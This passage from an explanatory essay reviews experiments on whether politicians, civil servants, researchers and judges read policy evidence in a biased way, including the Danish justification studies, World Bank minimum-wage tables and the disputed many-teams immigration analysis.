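
Having to justify their answers increased the councillors' gap by 19 points and reduced the citizens' gap by 17, but neither result is conclusive on its own. The councillors' result was barely statistically significant, so the true increase could be close to zero. The citizens' result was not significant (p = 0.09), and it weakened further when Christensen and Moynihan included people who had failed the attention check. The evidence that the two groups reacted differently is stronger, because that difference was significant with or without the inattentive citizens and after allowing for age, gender and education. It is therefore safer to conclude that politicians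 and citizens respond differently to the requirement than that it harms politicians or helps citizens.

When nobody had to justify an answer, councillors read the data more accurately than citizens. Councillors with the most reason to dislike the result got it right 57% of the time, against 32% for comparable citizens, a difference too large to be chance. When both groups had to justify their answers, councillors got it right 44% of the time and citizens 47%. The requirement eliminated the councillors' lead in reading unwelcome figures but didn't leave them much worse than the public.

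### Whether politicians tried harder

The councillors may simply have ignored the request. Christensen and Moynihan measured people's effort in a separate experiment on 718 councillors and 1,063 citizens, about two years after the first. Participants compared a public school and a private school on five measures. The information was hidden behind ten boxes on a web page. Each box showed its contents only while the cursor was on it, so the researchers could record how many boxes each person opened and for how long.

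Participants who expected to justify their choice did not open more boxes, but they had little room to, because more than 70% of each group opened all ten. They did spend longer reading. The average time rose from 24.3 to 29.3 seconds for councillors and from 14.4 to 16.5 seconds for citizens, although the citizens' increase was not quite statistically significant.

Politicians thus appear to have responded to the request with at least as much extra effort as citizens, but apparently directed it at something other than accuracy. However, this inference combines results from two experiments. The school task had no correct answer, since each school did better on some measures, so it cannot show whether the extra five seconds helped. Participants may also have spent some of that time composing the argument, because the request for it stayed visible below the boxes.

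### How office might reverse the effect

Christensen and Moynihan think the explanation lies in the politician's job. A citizen loses nothing by changing her mind about elder care after reading a table, but a councillor who was elected to keep care homes public and then praises a private supplier may have to explain himself to his party, reporters and the people who voted for him. Research on public commitments suggests that voters punish politicians who back down, and a reputation as a flip-flopper can last for years. Councillors also spend much of their time defending positions they have already taken. Asking for reasons may therefore lead a politician to prepare a defence of his answer, even when it leads a citizen to check hers.

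The experiment's wording may have encouraged this. It asked participants what they would emphasise in the table "to persuade the other person", which is close to what politicians do in a council debate. Asking politicians to list the weaknesses in their own answers might have had a different effect. But citizens answered the same persuasion question, and it seems to have made them more careful.

*Do the Right Thing* (1999) reports similar evidence from people who answer to clients. Staff at several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement, and accountability sometimes led them to emphasise the information most acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate. On this view, the effect of accountability depends largely on what the audience wants. Judges, whose audience expects them to set politics aside, appear less biased than the public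 on legal questions.

If councillors learn to react this way on the job, those who have served longer should react more strongly. The survey took place a year after a local election, so Christensen and Moynihan could compare 226 councillors in their first term with 352 who had served for at least five years. The justification requirement had no significant effect on the newcomers, whose gap went from about 42 to 47 points, while the experienced councillors' gap went from about 29 to 55. Without the requirement, the experienced councillors were if anything less biased than the newcomers.

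An effect that is significant in one group but not in another is not necessarily larger in the first. Here the difference between the two effects is smaller than its own standard error, so it could easily be chance. The pattern is therefore only weak evidence that councillors learn the reaction in office.

In their written responses, experienced councillors tended to cite the satisfaction figures when the table suited them. When it didn't, they more often turned to conditions in local government, such as fairness or the training of staff. Newcomers and citizens argued in much the same way whether they liked the table or not. Someone who had misread the numbers would presumably have cited them as support, so the change of subject suggests that some of the veterans had noticed what the table showed and chose to argue about something else. Christensen and Moynihan did not design the study to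 test this, and they describe the analysis as exploratory.

Another possibility is that holding office doesn't change people, and that those who run for office were already like this. To test this, Christensen and Moynihan looked at the citizens most interested in politics, assuming that they most resemble politicians. These citizens turned out to resemble politicians least, and they accounted for most of the improvement among citizens.

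That counts against the selection explanation, but interest in politics is only a rough substitute for what makes someone stand for election. People can follow the news closely without caring much who wins, while candidates usually have a side and are willing to defend it in public. Christensen suggests a better test, comparing people who narrowly won an election with people who narrowly lost. Both groups chose to run, so a difference between them would be easier to attribute to office itself.

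Accountability does not always backfire on politicians. In a field experiment by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler (2015), US state legislators received letters warning them that false statements could damage their reputations and chances of re-election. They were then less likely than other legislators to receive a negative rating from fact-checkers. Christensen and Moynihan's request, by contrast, carried no penalty for being wrong. However, fact-checkers rate what politicians say in public, so the letters may have made legislators speak more cautiously without changing how they read evidence.

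### Other explanations for the gaps

A councillor may know things about public and private suppliers that the table leaves out. If she has spent years dealing with complaints about private care homes, she may reasonably doubt that a private supplier is better even if 83 of its 100 users say they are satisfied. The elder-care figures are also not very strong evidence. If they came from a random sample of users, two equally good suppliers would show a difference that large about one time in ten. Participants had instructions to judge from the table alone, but some may have answered the more natural question of which supplier they would trust.

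The rehabilitation experiment is the best evidence against prior knowledge as the explanation. The five-row table covered about 1,600 patients and the one-row table only about 400. Sceptical but fair-minded readers should have accepted the result more often from the larger table, which is much harder to dismiss, but councillors who disliked the result did not. For this reason, Baekgaard and colleagues consider motivated reasoning the more likely explanation, though they accept that prior knowledge could account for the school and road results.

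Councillors might also have used the labels as a shortcut, without caring whether the public or private provider did better. Someone who believes that private firms are usually more efficient, and who doesn't want to divide 127 by 170, may simply guess "private". Baekgaard and colleagues point out that this would bias decisions just as badly. The remedy would differ, however, because it is easier to spare people a calculation than to change what they want to be true. The shortcut explanation is also hard to reconcile with the justification results, because people should rely less on a shortcut when they make more effort.

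Overload can explain, at most, why the gap grew as the table got longer. The school, road and elder-care tables had only four numbers each, and the gaps among councillors still reached 54 points.

A harder problem is that a councillor may have seen that the private supplier did better and still refused to say so. Paying American partisans for accuracy made them drop many of the party-friendly answers they gave in surveys, but the Danish researchers paid nobody. If councillors did hold back answers they knew to be right, the experiments exaggerate how badly politicians misread data and show instead how reluctant they are to concede a point. Misreading and reluctance can lead to the same vote in council, but only a councillor who has read the data correctly can act on it when nobody is watching.

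The study's setting may also limit how far its findings apply. The researchers told participants that the figures were invented, and no real care home depended on their answers. The choice took little time, and the better supplier was ahead by only eight or nine points. Few of the councillors were full-time politicians, so members of a national parliament might behave differently. Politicians may also take real research findings more seriously than an invented table. Lee's *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (2021) examined this possibility with state and local officials in the United States.

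Evidence from actual decisions is scarce and indirect. *The Policy Consequences of Motivated Information Processing Among the Partisan Elite* analyses changes in the US federal budget. Among budget lines that lawmakers cut, large cuts were more common when Democrats controlled more of the institutions that make laws, even though Democrats are usually more willing to spend. The article attributes this to legislators paying too little attention to information that goes against their preferences until the mismatch is too big to ignore, when they must make a large correction. But budget records show only what legislators did, and a party that controls more institutions may also find it easier to pass large changes of any kind.

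The pattern was stronger in years without an election. This is the opposite of what one would expect if facing voters made politicians more biased, as the Danish justification experiment might suggest.

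## Civil servants and development professionals

Danish councillors win office by taking sides, so their partisan reading of figures about outsourcing is not very surprising. Governments, by contrast, hire civil servants for what they know and forbid them to take sides. A British law of 2010 requires civil servants to show integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality, and the World Bank, which lends to poorer countries, has similar rules for its staff. The sociologist Max Weber thought a bureaucracy was at its best when it kept "love, hatred, and all purely personal, irrational, and emotional elements" out of its work. Politicians rely on these officials to turn research into policy options, so an official's bias can shape a decision before any politician has seen the evidence.

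### Aid officials and the minimum wage

Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, surveyed random samples of professional staff at the World Bank and at the Department for International Development (DfID), which then ran Britain's foreign aid. The samples included staff at headquarters and in country offices. At the World Bank, 2,053 of 4,724 people replied (43%), and at DfID, 825 of 1,148 did (72%). The total of 2,878 is about three times the number of Danish councillors in the outsourcing experiments.

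Each official read one table, with the same numbers as in the American gun-control experiment. A fifth of them read about a skin cream. The rest read about a country that had let local authorities set their own minimum wages. Their table gave the number of places where the incomes of the poorest 40% had risen or fallen four years later, for authorities that raised the minimum wage and for those that left it alone. As before, swapping the column headings reversed the correct answer. The officials chose the correct answer this often:

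| | Correct answer: rash or incomes improved | Correct answer: rash or incomes got worse | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cream | 58% | 72% | 65% |
| Minimum wage | 41% | 48% | 45% |

Staff at the two organisations did about equally well, and so did staff at headquarters and in country offices. The World Bank (2015) had already published its own staff's results in that year's *World Development Report*, noting that neither cognitive ability nor seniority explained the fall in accuracy.

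The officials read the neutral skin-cream table more accurately than the American public did. Even Americans in the top half of the numeracy scores got it right only 48% of the time. But no ordinary citizens answered the minimum-wage question, so the survey cannot show whether officials lose more or less accuracy than the public when a topic becomes political.

### Why they did worse than guessing

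Guessing between two answers would be right half the time on average. The officials' score of 45% was below that by more than chance would explain, so something must have drawn them towards the wrong answer.

The most likely cause is that some officials took a shortcut, stopping at the largest number, 223, without comparing rates. The shortcut gives the wrong answer, comparing rates gives the right one, and guessing is right half the time. A score of 45% therefore means that, however many officials guessed, those who took the shortcut outnumbered those who compared rates by 10 percentage points. On the skin-cream table, those who compared rates were ahead by 30 points.

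Political feeling may have made the shortcut more tempting, but the two questions were also worded differently. The skin-cream text explained that rashes sometimes clear up on their own, that researchers therefore need an untreated group for comparison, and that the groups' unequal sizes did not matter. The minimum-wage text included no such explanation. The skin-cream answers also explicitly compared users with non-users, while the minimum-wage answers were only that poor people's incomes fall, or rise, "when the minimum wage is increased". An official who saw that incomes had risen in three-quarters of the places that raised the wage could reasonably have chosen "rise", which the researchers counted as a mistake. Some of the 20-point fall may therefore come from the wording rather than politics.

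### How much ideology explains

Later in the survey, the officials rated their own views on income inequality from 1 (incomes should be more equal) to 10 (incomes should differ more, as an incentive to work). Banuri and colleagues expected officials near 1 to welcome evidence that minimum wages help the poor, and those near 10 to welcome evidence that minimum wages don't.

When the table showed that a higher minimum wage hurt the poor, the most strongly egalitarian officials were 6.3 percentage points less likely to read it correctly than colleagues with neutral views. When it showed that a higher minimum wage helped them, the strongest supporters of inequality were 7.2 points less likely to read it correctly. These views made no difference to how officials read the skin-cream tables.

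This is a gap of about 13 or 14 points between the two ends of the scale on each table. The equivalent gaps among Danish councillors were 24 to 51 points. Officials may well be less partisan than politicians, but the comparison is rough. The councillors answered three questions about outsourcing itself, while the officials answered one general question about inequality, which is only loosely related to minimum wages. An imprecise measure of people's views tends to make their bias look smaller than it is.

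Ideology accounts for very little of the fall from 65% to 45%. An egalitarian loses accuracy on one minimum-wage table but gains about as much on the other, so the two effects nearly cancel in the average. The regression results imply that officials with exactly neutral views were also right only about 45% of the time.

The separate versions of the table support this conclusion. The average official leaned slightly towards equality, at about 4.7 on a scale whose midpoint is 5.5. If that lean had caused the fall, accuracy should have dropped only in the version where a higher minimum wage hurt the poor. It dropped by 24 points in that version, but also by 17 points in the version where a higher minimum wage helped them. Ideology would predict a difference in this direction, but seven points could be due to chance. The clear evidence of political bias in this survey is therefore the difference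 of 13 or 14 points between the two ends of the scale, and most of the better-known 20-point fall has another cause.

### What expertise changed

The officials also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one well-known puzzle of this kind, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and people have to work out when it covered half the lake. Many answer 24 days, but the right answer is 47. When the researchers took the officials' other characteristics into account, they found these effects on the chance of reading a table correctly:

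| | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Minimum wage instead of skin cream | −20 |
| Each correct answer on the reasoning test | +5 |
| Highest degree in economics | +7 |
| Highest degree in development | +2 (could be chance) |
| Works on poverty | −2 (could be chance) |

An economist with full marks on the reasoning test was thus over 20 points more accurate than a non-economist who scored zero, roughly enough to offset the accuracy lost on the political topic. But economists and staff who worked on poverty lost about as much accuracy as everyone else when the topic changed from skin cream to the minimum wage. The evidence on poverty specialists is weak, because only about 50 of them would have seen the skin-cream table. The result for economists rests on larger numbers, but it covers only the drop in accuracy between topics, so it does not show whether their own politics swayed them less.

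Reasoning ability helped more when the table showed that a higher minimum wage helped the poor. Each correct puzzle answer was then worth nearly 7 points, compared with about 2, which could be chance, when the table showed that it hurt them. Since the staff leaned towards equality, ability may have helped mainly when the answer was welcome, as it did in the gun-control experiment. The lean was slight, however, so this is weak evidence.

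Development specialists can misjudge the people they serve. The World Bank asked its staff how poor people in Nairobi would answer certain questions, then put the same questions to a sample of poor people there. About 42% of staff predicted that most would agree that vaccines are risky because they can cause sterilisation, but only 11% of those sampled agreed. Neither staff who worked on poverty nor staff in country offices predicted more accurately than their colleagues.

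Experience may even make officials overconfident. Lourenço, Vakis and Zoratto (2025), in *The Behavioral Professional*, cite research in which more experienced bureaucrats were more likely to overrate their own expertise. They also point out that officials often learn late, or never, whether a decision worked, so they have little chance to correct mistaken beliefs.

### Flemish officials and political attention

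Migchelbrink, Raymaekers and colleagues (2024), in *Public officials' motivated reasoning and their interpretation of policy information*, found much less sign of bias when they repeated the Danish design with officials of the Flemish government in Belgium, which strongly emphasizes evidence in policy-making. Of the 1,556 managers, analysts and policy staff they invited, 438 (28%) completed the survey, and 92% of these had a university degree.

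The officials first answered the same three questions about outsourcing as the Danish councillors. They then had to advise which of two providers should run road maintenance or elder care for the whole region. One provider had satisfied 83% of its users and the other 75%. As in Denmark, the providers were labelled either neutrally or as "public" and "private".

Almost everyone chose correctly. About 11% made a mistake when the providers were anonymous, 10.8% when the private one was better, and 5.5% when the public one was better, and these differences could be due to chance. Danish councillors had misread similar anonymous tables about a quarter of the time. Officials who favoured public provision did slightly better on both labelled tables, though this could also be due to chance. If they had been as biased as the councillors, they should have done clearly worse when the private provider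 was better.

In Migchelbrink and colleagues' study, officials made errors at almost the same rate when the better provider was private as when it was anonymous. The paper does report one sign of prejudice against private firms, a regression estimate that officials were much less likely to identify the better provider when it was private. But that estimate applies to an official who scores zero on a pro-public scale that starts at 1.

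In a second experiment, the same officials compared a public and a private organisation bidding to build student housing. Each official was told that politicians had limited, some or strong interest in their advice. The researchers expected strong interest to make officials more careful and so less biased, but it made no detectable difference to accuracy or to the influence of officials' views on outsourcing. Mistakes were most common when there was some interest, and Migchelbrink and colleagues suggest that officials are then least sure what politicians want. With only 72 to 74 people reading each version, that pattern could also be chance.

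The Flemish results are compatible with those from the World Bank and DfID. In the first Flemish experiment, about 110 people read each version and only six to twelve of them made a mistake, which left few errors that ideology could explain. Banuri and colleagues had more than 900 people read each minimum-wage table, and even then the effect of ideology was only moderately clear. A bias of the same size would probably have gone unnoticed in Flanders. The Flemish officials may also have cared less about who maintains the roads than aid officials care about inequality, particularly since public and private bodies often provide such services together.

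### Whether the duty of impartiality helps

Neither study can measure the effect of the duty, because all the participants were subject to one. The most direct test would compare officials with politicians on the same task. Migchelbrink and colleagues describe one such comparison, in which Lerusse and Van de Walle (2022) asked local politicians and local officials to choose between local and non-local suppliers. The two groups were about equally inclined to let their preferences guide how they read the evidence. Another study found motivated reasoning about performance data among public high-school teachers, who are also public employees.

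Most large public bodies back up the duty with procedures such as peer review and cost-benefit analysis. Banuri and colleagues doubt that these procedures are as impartial as they look. Officials often know which reviewers will be sympathetic, and they can put a debatable assumption in a footnote or appendix where few people will question it. In a small follow-up at DfID, participants read the tables somewhat better when they discussed them in pairs, but they were also seeing the question for the second time.

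The same staff had trouble with decisions that had little to do with ideology. *Policy professionals can't defeat their own biases*, the World Bank's 2018 summary of the survey, describes a $500 million project that was unlikely to achieve anything. When 30% of the money had been spent, staff put the likelihood that they would spend the rest at 40% on average. When 70% had been spent, they put it at 49%, although money already spent is no reason to spend more. They also thought their colleagues would be more willing than they were to continue, so some may have been following what they believed was normal in their office.

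### Subject expertise and training

Expertise may protect against some of these other errors. *Expertise and Responsiveness to Behavioural Biases in Public Organisations*, a later study by Banuri, tested World Bank staff on three of them: judging a decision by its outcome, caring more about one identifiable victim than about many anonymous ones, and following the majority. Subject knowledge reduced some of these biases. None of the three involves interpreting evidence that contradicts one's own view, so the study reveals little about confirmation bias.

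Organisations can also try to train officials out of their biases. Márquez and Scartascini (2026), in *Training Minds, Shaping Policies*, evaluated a free online course in behavioural economics for Latin American officials. They randomly assigned people to take a seven-question test before or after the course. Six of the questions had a right answer, and those tested afterwards got about 1.3 more of them right, a large improvement. They did about 20 points better on the lily-pad puzzle, but no better on a choice between two ways of fighting an epidemic, where a guaranteed outcome looked more attractive than a gamble that would save more lives on average.

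Only 202 of the 1,410 people who registered finished the course, and people with more than 15 years' experience were less likely to finish. The gains therefore apply to a motivated and mostly less experienced minority, and the researchers measured them as soon as the course ended. In the aid officials' survey, people who did better on puzzles like those in the test read tables more accurately, so a course like this might reduce officials' mistakes in general. But the test included no evidence that participants would like or dislike for political reasons, so it could not measure whether the course makes officials fairer to figures they would rather not believe.

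## Researchers who produce the evidence

The councillors and officials in these experiments read figures that somebody else had prepared. Researchers produce such figures, so their preferences can shape a result before any policy-maker sees it. Researchers have long training in handling evidence, and their peers check their work before publication. But researchers make many decisions that neither reviewers nor readers see.

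### Where a preference can enter

Suppose an economist studies whether a higher minimum wage harms poor workers. She may ask about lost jobs if she worries about unemployment, or about family incomes if she worries about poverty. She then picks a sample, such as all workers or only teenagers in restaurants, and a measure, such as jobs or hours worked. Her statistical model determines which regions she compares and which differences between them she adjusts for. Finally, she decides which results to report. She could defend each of these choices, and her readers see only the ones she made.

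If five of the choices have two reasonable options each, she can analyse the same data in 32 ways. Suppose the minimum wage has no effect, and each analysis has a 5% chance of showing one by luck. If the analyses were independent, the chance that at least one of them showed an effect would be 81%. Because they use the same data, the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this branching set of choices a "garden of forking paths".

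A researcher can bias her results without being dishonest. She may look for a mistake and try another model if her first result disappoints her, but start writing it up if it pleases her. Numerate partisans seem to have done something similar with the gun-control table, checking the numbers more carefully when the apparent result went against their politics.

Reviewers can also favor findings that suit their politics. In a 1975 experiment by Stephen Abramowitz and colleagues, psychologists reviewed one of two manuscripts about students who had occupied a campus building. The manuscripts differed only in whether the activists had higher or lower wellbeing than other students, and left-leaning reviewers gave better ratings to the version in which the activists' wellbeing was higher. Norwegian researchers in a 2022 experiment also rated a study's design more highly when its conclusion suited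 left-liberal views. As with the death-penalty ratings, some of the difference may reflect reasonable doubt about a surprising result.

### One question, 71 sets of answers

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave 73 teams of social scientists the same international survey data to see how much researchers' choices affect results. The teams had to test whether immigration reduces public support for government programmes such as health care, housing and pensions. They first reproduced an earlier study that had found no such effect, then designed their own analysis and submitted a plan before running it. Everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found, which removed the usual incentive to find a striking result.

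Seventy-one teams produced estimates, from 1,253 statistical models. Just over half of the estimates showed no clear effect, a quarter showed that immigration reduced support, and 17% showed that it increased support. Breznau and colleagues catalogued 107 common features of the teams and their methods, but these explained less than 5% of the variation in the estimates. Neither the researchers' expertise nor their attitudes to immigration were significantly linked to the results.

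The teams disagreed less than these percentages suggest. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, calculated that 90% of the estimates were within 0.037 standard deviations of zero, less than a fifth of the usual benchmark for a "small" effect. In a survey of tens of thousands of people, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke (2023), in *Reply to Mathur et al*, agreed that they should have paid more attention to effect sizes.

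### The link with researchers' politics

Before the analysis began, the researchers said whether their own country's immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Nearly half strongly favoured relaxing them, and fewer than 8% wanted them tougher. The economist George Borjas noticed a link between these answers and the results. *158 scientists used the same data, but their politics predicted the results* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Breznau at first expected the link to disappear under further testing.

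Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, examined the 158 researchers in the 71 teams. They classed a team as pro-immigration if more than half its members strongly favoured relaxing the laws. With rare exceptions, one member who wanted tougher laws was enough to make a team anti-immigration. The three groups' results were as follows:

| | Anti-immigration (9 teams) | Moderate (31 teams) | Pro-immigration (31 teams) |
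|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | −0.019 | −0.008 | 0.014 |
| Estimates that were significant and among the lowest tenth | 11.9% | 8.6% | 2.8% |
| Estimates that were significant and among the highest tenth | 3.7% | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| Average referee score | 0.03 | 0.35 | −0.33 |

Borjas and Breznau interpret an estimate of 0.01 to mean that one more immigrant per hundred residents raises support for social programmes by one percentage point. The average estimates from the pro- and anti-immigration teams differ by 0.033. After adjusting for the teams' size, skills, experience and academic disciplines, the difference is 0.085, with a margin of error from about 0.02 to 0.15, so it could be small or very large.

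They traced much of this difference to five choices:

- whether to combine answers about different programmes into one score
- whether to count all immigrants living in a country or only the yearly net inflow
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for the fact that people surveyed in the same country and year resemble one another
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

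No single choice mattered much, but combinations of them did. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest average estimates, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest. Borjas and Breznau calculated that the five choices accounted for 68% of the difference between the two groups, or 54% with another measure of the teams' politics. These shares may be too high, because when only one group used a combination, the average for that combination comes entirely from that group's own results and necessarily matches them.

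The referee scores came from other participants, who rated descriptions of the models without knowing which teams had produced them or what the results were. After the same adjustments, pro-immigration teams scored 0.65 standard deviations below moderate teams, and anti-immigration teams scored 0.44 below. Strong views may lead to worse methods, but Borjas and Breznau accept that referees may instead have preferred conventional models, which tended to show no effect. Their supplementary materials (2026) also show that teams with better statistical skills got lower scores, which suggests that the scores didn't measure quality alone.

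The researchers had also said beforehand whether they believed immigration reduces support for social programmes. This belief was almost unrelated to their views on immigration law, and it did not predict their estimates. If the link between their politics and their estimates is real, it therefore looks more like motivated reasoning than confirmation bias. However, it is not obvious which result a supporter of immigration would want. Borjas and Breznau treat support for social programmes as a sign of social cohesion, but a libertarian might favour immigration partly because they hope it will weaken the welfare state.

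### The case against the link

The sociologists Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced these numbers but rejected the conclusion. They objected mainly to how Borjas and Breznau adjusted for academic discipline. The adjustment sorted teams into categories by their mix of disciplines, and some categories contained only one team. A team alone in its category cannot affect the estimated link with politics, because the adjustment matches that team's average exactly. Auspurg and Brüderl found that this effectively removed 80 estimates from four teams, all of which contradicted the link. When they corrected the coding, the link was no longer statistically significant.

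They also objected that Borjas and Breznau had measured the estimates and weighted the teams differently from an earlier paper that Breznau co-wrote using the same data. With the earlier paper's methods, the link was indistinguishable from zero.

*No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, an article on the dispute, describes a further problem, which statisticians call suppression. The link is weak in the raw data and becomes clear only after adjusting for discipline. With no adjustments and every team weighted equally, the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams is 0.05, which could be chance. Adjusting for discipline alone doubles it to 0.10. Borjas and Breznau justify the adjustment by saying that disciplines teach different methods and may attract people with different politics. That is a good reason to compare researchers within the same discipline, but it doesn't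 explain why politics should matter twice as much in that comparison.

Both sides tried many models to show that they had not picked a convenient one. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 and found a significant link in 88% of them, though they counted results as significant at the 10% level, looser than the usual 5%. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 and found a significant link in only three, all close to Borjas and Breznau's preferred version. Running hundreds of models doesn't settle a dispute if the two sides disagree about which features all the models should share.

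Borjas and Breznau (2026) replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that the claim of a coding error was false and that nothing in the critique required them to correct their conclusions. They also pointed out that their original paper had acknowledged its small sample.

The article on the dispute suggests that the study could be read as showing "no detectable bias". Auspurg and Brüderl conclude only that it provides no robust evidence of bias. There were nine anti-immigration teams, too few to rule out a moderate bias. Breznau and Borjas call the adjusted difference "numerically important" in their paper, but they wrote in *City Journal* that "the average impact of this skew was small" and that the extremes stood out. The results at the extremes come from few teams, and the anti-immigration group supplied only 134 of the 1,253 models.

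Borjas and Breznau argue that the 2022 study missed the link between politics and results because it compared teams while adjusting for their methods. Their general point is sound, since such an adjustment hides any effect that politics has through the choice of methods. But Breznau and colleagues had also checked the simple correlation between attitudes and results, and found nothing significant. The best-supported finding is therefore that capable researchers with the same data and question can reach different conclusions, for reasons that mostly remain unknown.

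### Economists' politics and their published estimates

Published research shows a broader pattern, though it is harder to interpret. In *Political Language in Economics*, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024) identified some American economists as left- or right-leaning from their campaign donations and the petitions they had signed. They then trained an algorithm to predict these leanings from phrases in the economists' articles, such as "food stamps", which was more typical of the left, and "rent seeking", which was more typical of the right. They compared the predicted leanings of many more economists with their published estimates on subjects such as minimum wages, job training and trade unions. Left-leaning economists tended to report estimates that favoured government intervention, while right-leaning economists tended to report ones that favoured free markets.

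The best-known result concerns how strongly top earners' taxable income responds to taxes. Economists measure this with an elasticity, *e*, the percentage by which reported income rises when people keep 1% more of each extra dollar. Jelveh and colleagues found an elasticity of 0.13 for the estimates with the most left-wing authors and 0.48 for those with the most right-wing authors. A common formula puts the tax rate that raises the most revenue from top earners at 1/(1 + *ae*), where *a* describes how income is distributed at the top and is about 1.5 in the United States. With this formula, the two elasticities give rates of 84% and 58%. Most pairs of economists would differ by much less.

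A correlation like this can't show that politics caused the estimates. An economist who finds that high taxes discourage work may become more conservative as a result, or her university may have taught her both a method and a political outlook. The algorithm also infers politics from the wording of articles, which is affected by their findings. Jelveh and colleagues say that they cannot establish causality. Their results don't show which side is closer to the truth, but they do show that an economist's politics partly predict her estimates, which would be surprising if professional methods removed all trace of political preference.

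### What the safeguards can catch

Preregistration makes it harder to change an analysis after seeing an unwelcome result, because anyone can compare the article with the plan. It can't remove a preference that was already in the plan. An economist who wants to find job losses, and knows they are most likely to appear among teenagers, can preregister a study of teenagers. A vague plan also restricts little, and many of the immigration teams' plans weren't detailed enough to cover the models they later ran.

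Sharing data and code exposes outright mistakes. The organisers of the immigration study reran every team's code, and some teams' results changed after the organisers found errors. Public data also let Borjas challenge the 2022 study, and let Auspurg and Brüderl challenge his work. But shared files usually do not include the analyses a researcher tried and abandoned.

Many-team studies show how far a result depends on who analysed the data. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five researchers retest it on the original data. Of 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. Reanalysts who rated their own statistical expertise highly were no more likely to match the original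 result. The average effect was 0.49 standard deviations in the reanalyses and 0.73 in the original studies. The gap is consistent with the original researchers having favoured analyses that produced larger effects, although the reanalysts may have favoured ones that produced smaller effects.

Such studies can still mislead. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, argues that the immigration teams were testing several hypotheses, because they could choose among different measures of immigration and six questions about social programmes. Some of their disagreement may therefore come from a loosely defined question. Agreement between teams is not conclusive either, because they all use the same data. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) warns that averaging their results as if each team had collected its own data understates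 the uncertainty. Researchers also do not necessarily learn from one another's results. The immigration teams could revise their models after seeing the others' results, but none did.

### What a policy-maker can infer

The margin of error in a single study normally covers only chance variation in the data, so a policy-maker should treat it as the minimum uncertainty. The additional uncertainty depends on the type of research. In Aczel and colleagues' study, all the reanalysts agreed with the original conclusion for nearly half of the experiments but fewer than a third of the observational studies.

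How well findings hold up under alternative analyses also varies by field. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) reports that, on average, only 25% of alternative analyses supported a published claim, though differences in the data may explain part of this low rate. By contrast, *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) found that alternative analyses had major effects on fewer than 10% of the medical findings it had reproduced.

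A body of studies is a better guide than a single study because errors that differ from study to study tend to cancel out, but errors that the studies share remain. Suppose each study misses the truth by about 0.05 because of its own choices, and all of them also lean 0.02 in one direction because most researchers in the field hold similar views. Averaging 100 studies reduces the first error to about 0.005, which makes the average look very precise, but leaves the second at 0.02. Breznau and Borjas similarly warn that a scientific consensus can be biased when most researchers feel strongly in the same direction.

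A policy-maker should therefore check whether researchers with different politics reach similar results. If they do, a shared political preference is unlikely to be the explanation. If they don't, she can ask how their choices of sample, measure or model differ, and whether those choices suit her decision. A minister who wants to know how a higher minimum wage would affect teenagers has good reason to prefer a study of teenagers, whatever its author's politics.

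## Judges and forecasters: when training and feedback help

Training did not stop economists' estimates from varying with their politics. Legal training seems to do better, at least on the kind of problem it prepares people for. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, gave two invented legal cases to 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Each case required interpreting an ambiguous law and had two versions that differed only in a politically charged detail with no legal relevance. If people with the same values ruled differently in the two versions, the politics of that detail must have influenced them.

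### The police officer and the family-planning centre

In one case, a police officer had told his sister, who owned a family-planning centre, that one of her job applicants belonged to a group of activists. He knew this from a confidential police file. A state law made it a crime for a government employee to "knowingly" violate a ban on releasing such information. The officer admitted that he knew the file was confidential, but said he had never heard of the law. Participants, acting as appeal judges, had to decide what "knowingly" covered. The officer was guilty if it meant only that he knew what he was disclosing, but he had a defence if it also meant that he knew a law forbade it. The US Supreme Court has interpreted similar laws in both ways, so the wording alone could not settle the question.

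For half the participants, the centre gave advice on birth control and abortion, and the applicant belonged to an anti-abortion group. For the other half, the centre was a religious one that counselled women on alternatives to abortion, and the applicant belonged to an abortion-rights group.

Participants also answered four questions about their values, such as whether the country had gone too far in pushing equal rights. Kahan and colleagues expected the case to divide two groups. Egalitarian individualists value equality and personal choice, and tend to support abortion rights. Hierarchical communitarians value traditional roles and duties to the community, and tend to oppose them. The first group should have been keener to convict an officer who helped the religious centre, and the second an officer who helped the centre that advised on abortion. These shares of each group found that he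 had broken the law:

| | Egalitarian individualists, abortion-advice centre | Egalitarian individualists, religious centre | Hierarchical communitarians, abortion-advice centre | Hierarchical communitarians, religious centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 52% | 60% | 53% | 39% |
| Law students | 65% | 86% | 78% | 63% |
| Lawyers | 88% | 95% | 83% | 82% |

The students were more inclined than the public to convict the defendant, but the choice of centre influenced them at least as much as it influenced the public. More than 80% of lawyers in every group convicted him. A clear majority of judges also convicted him, and their values made no consistent difference.

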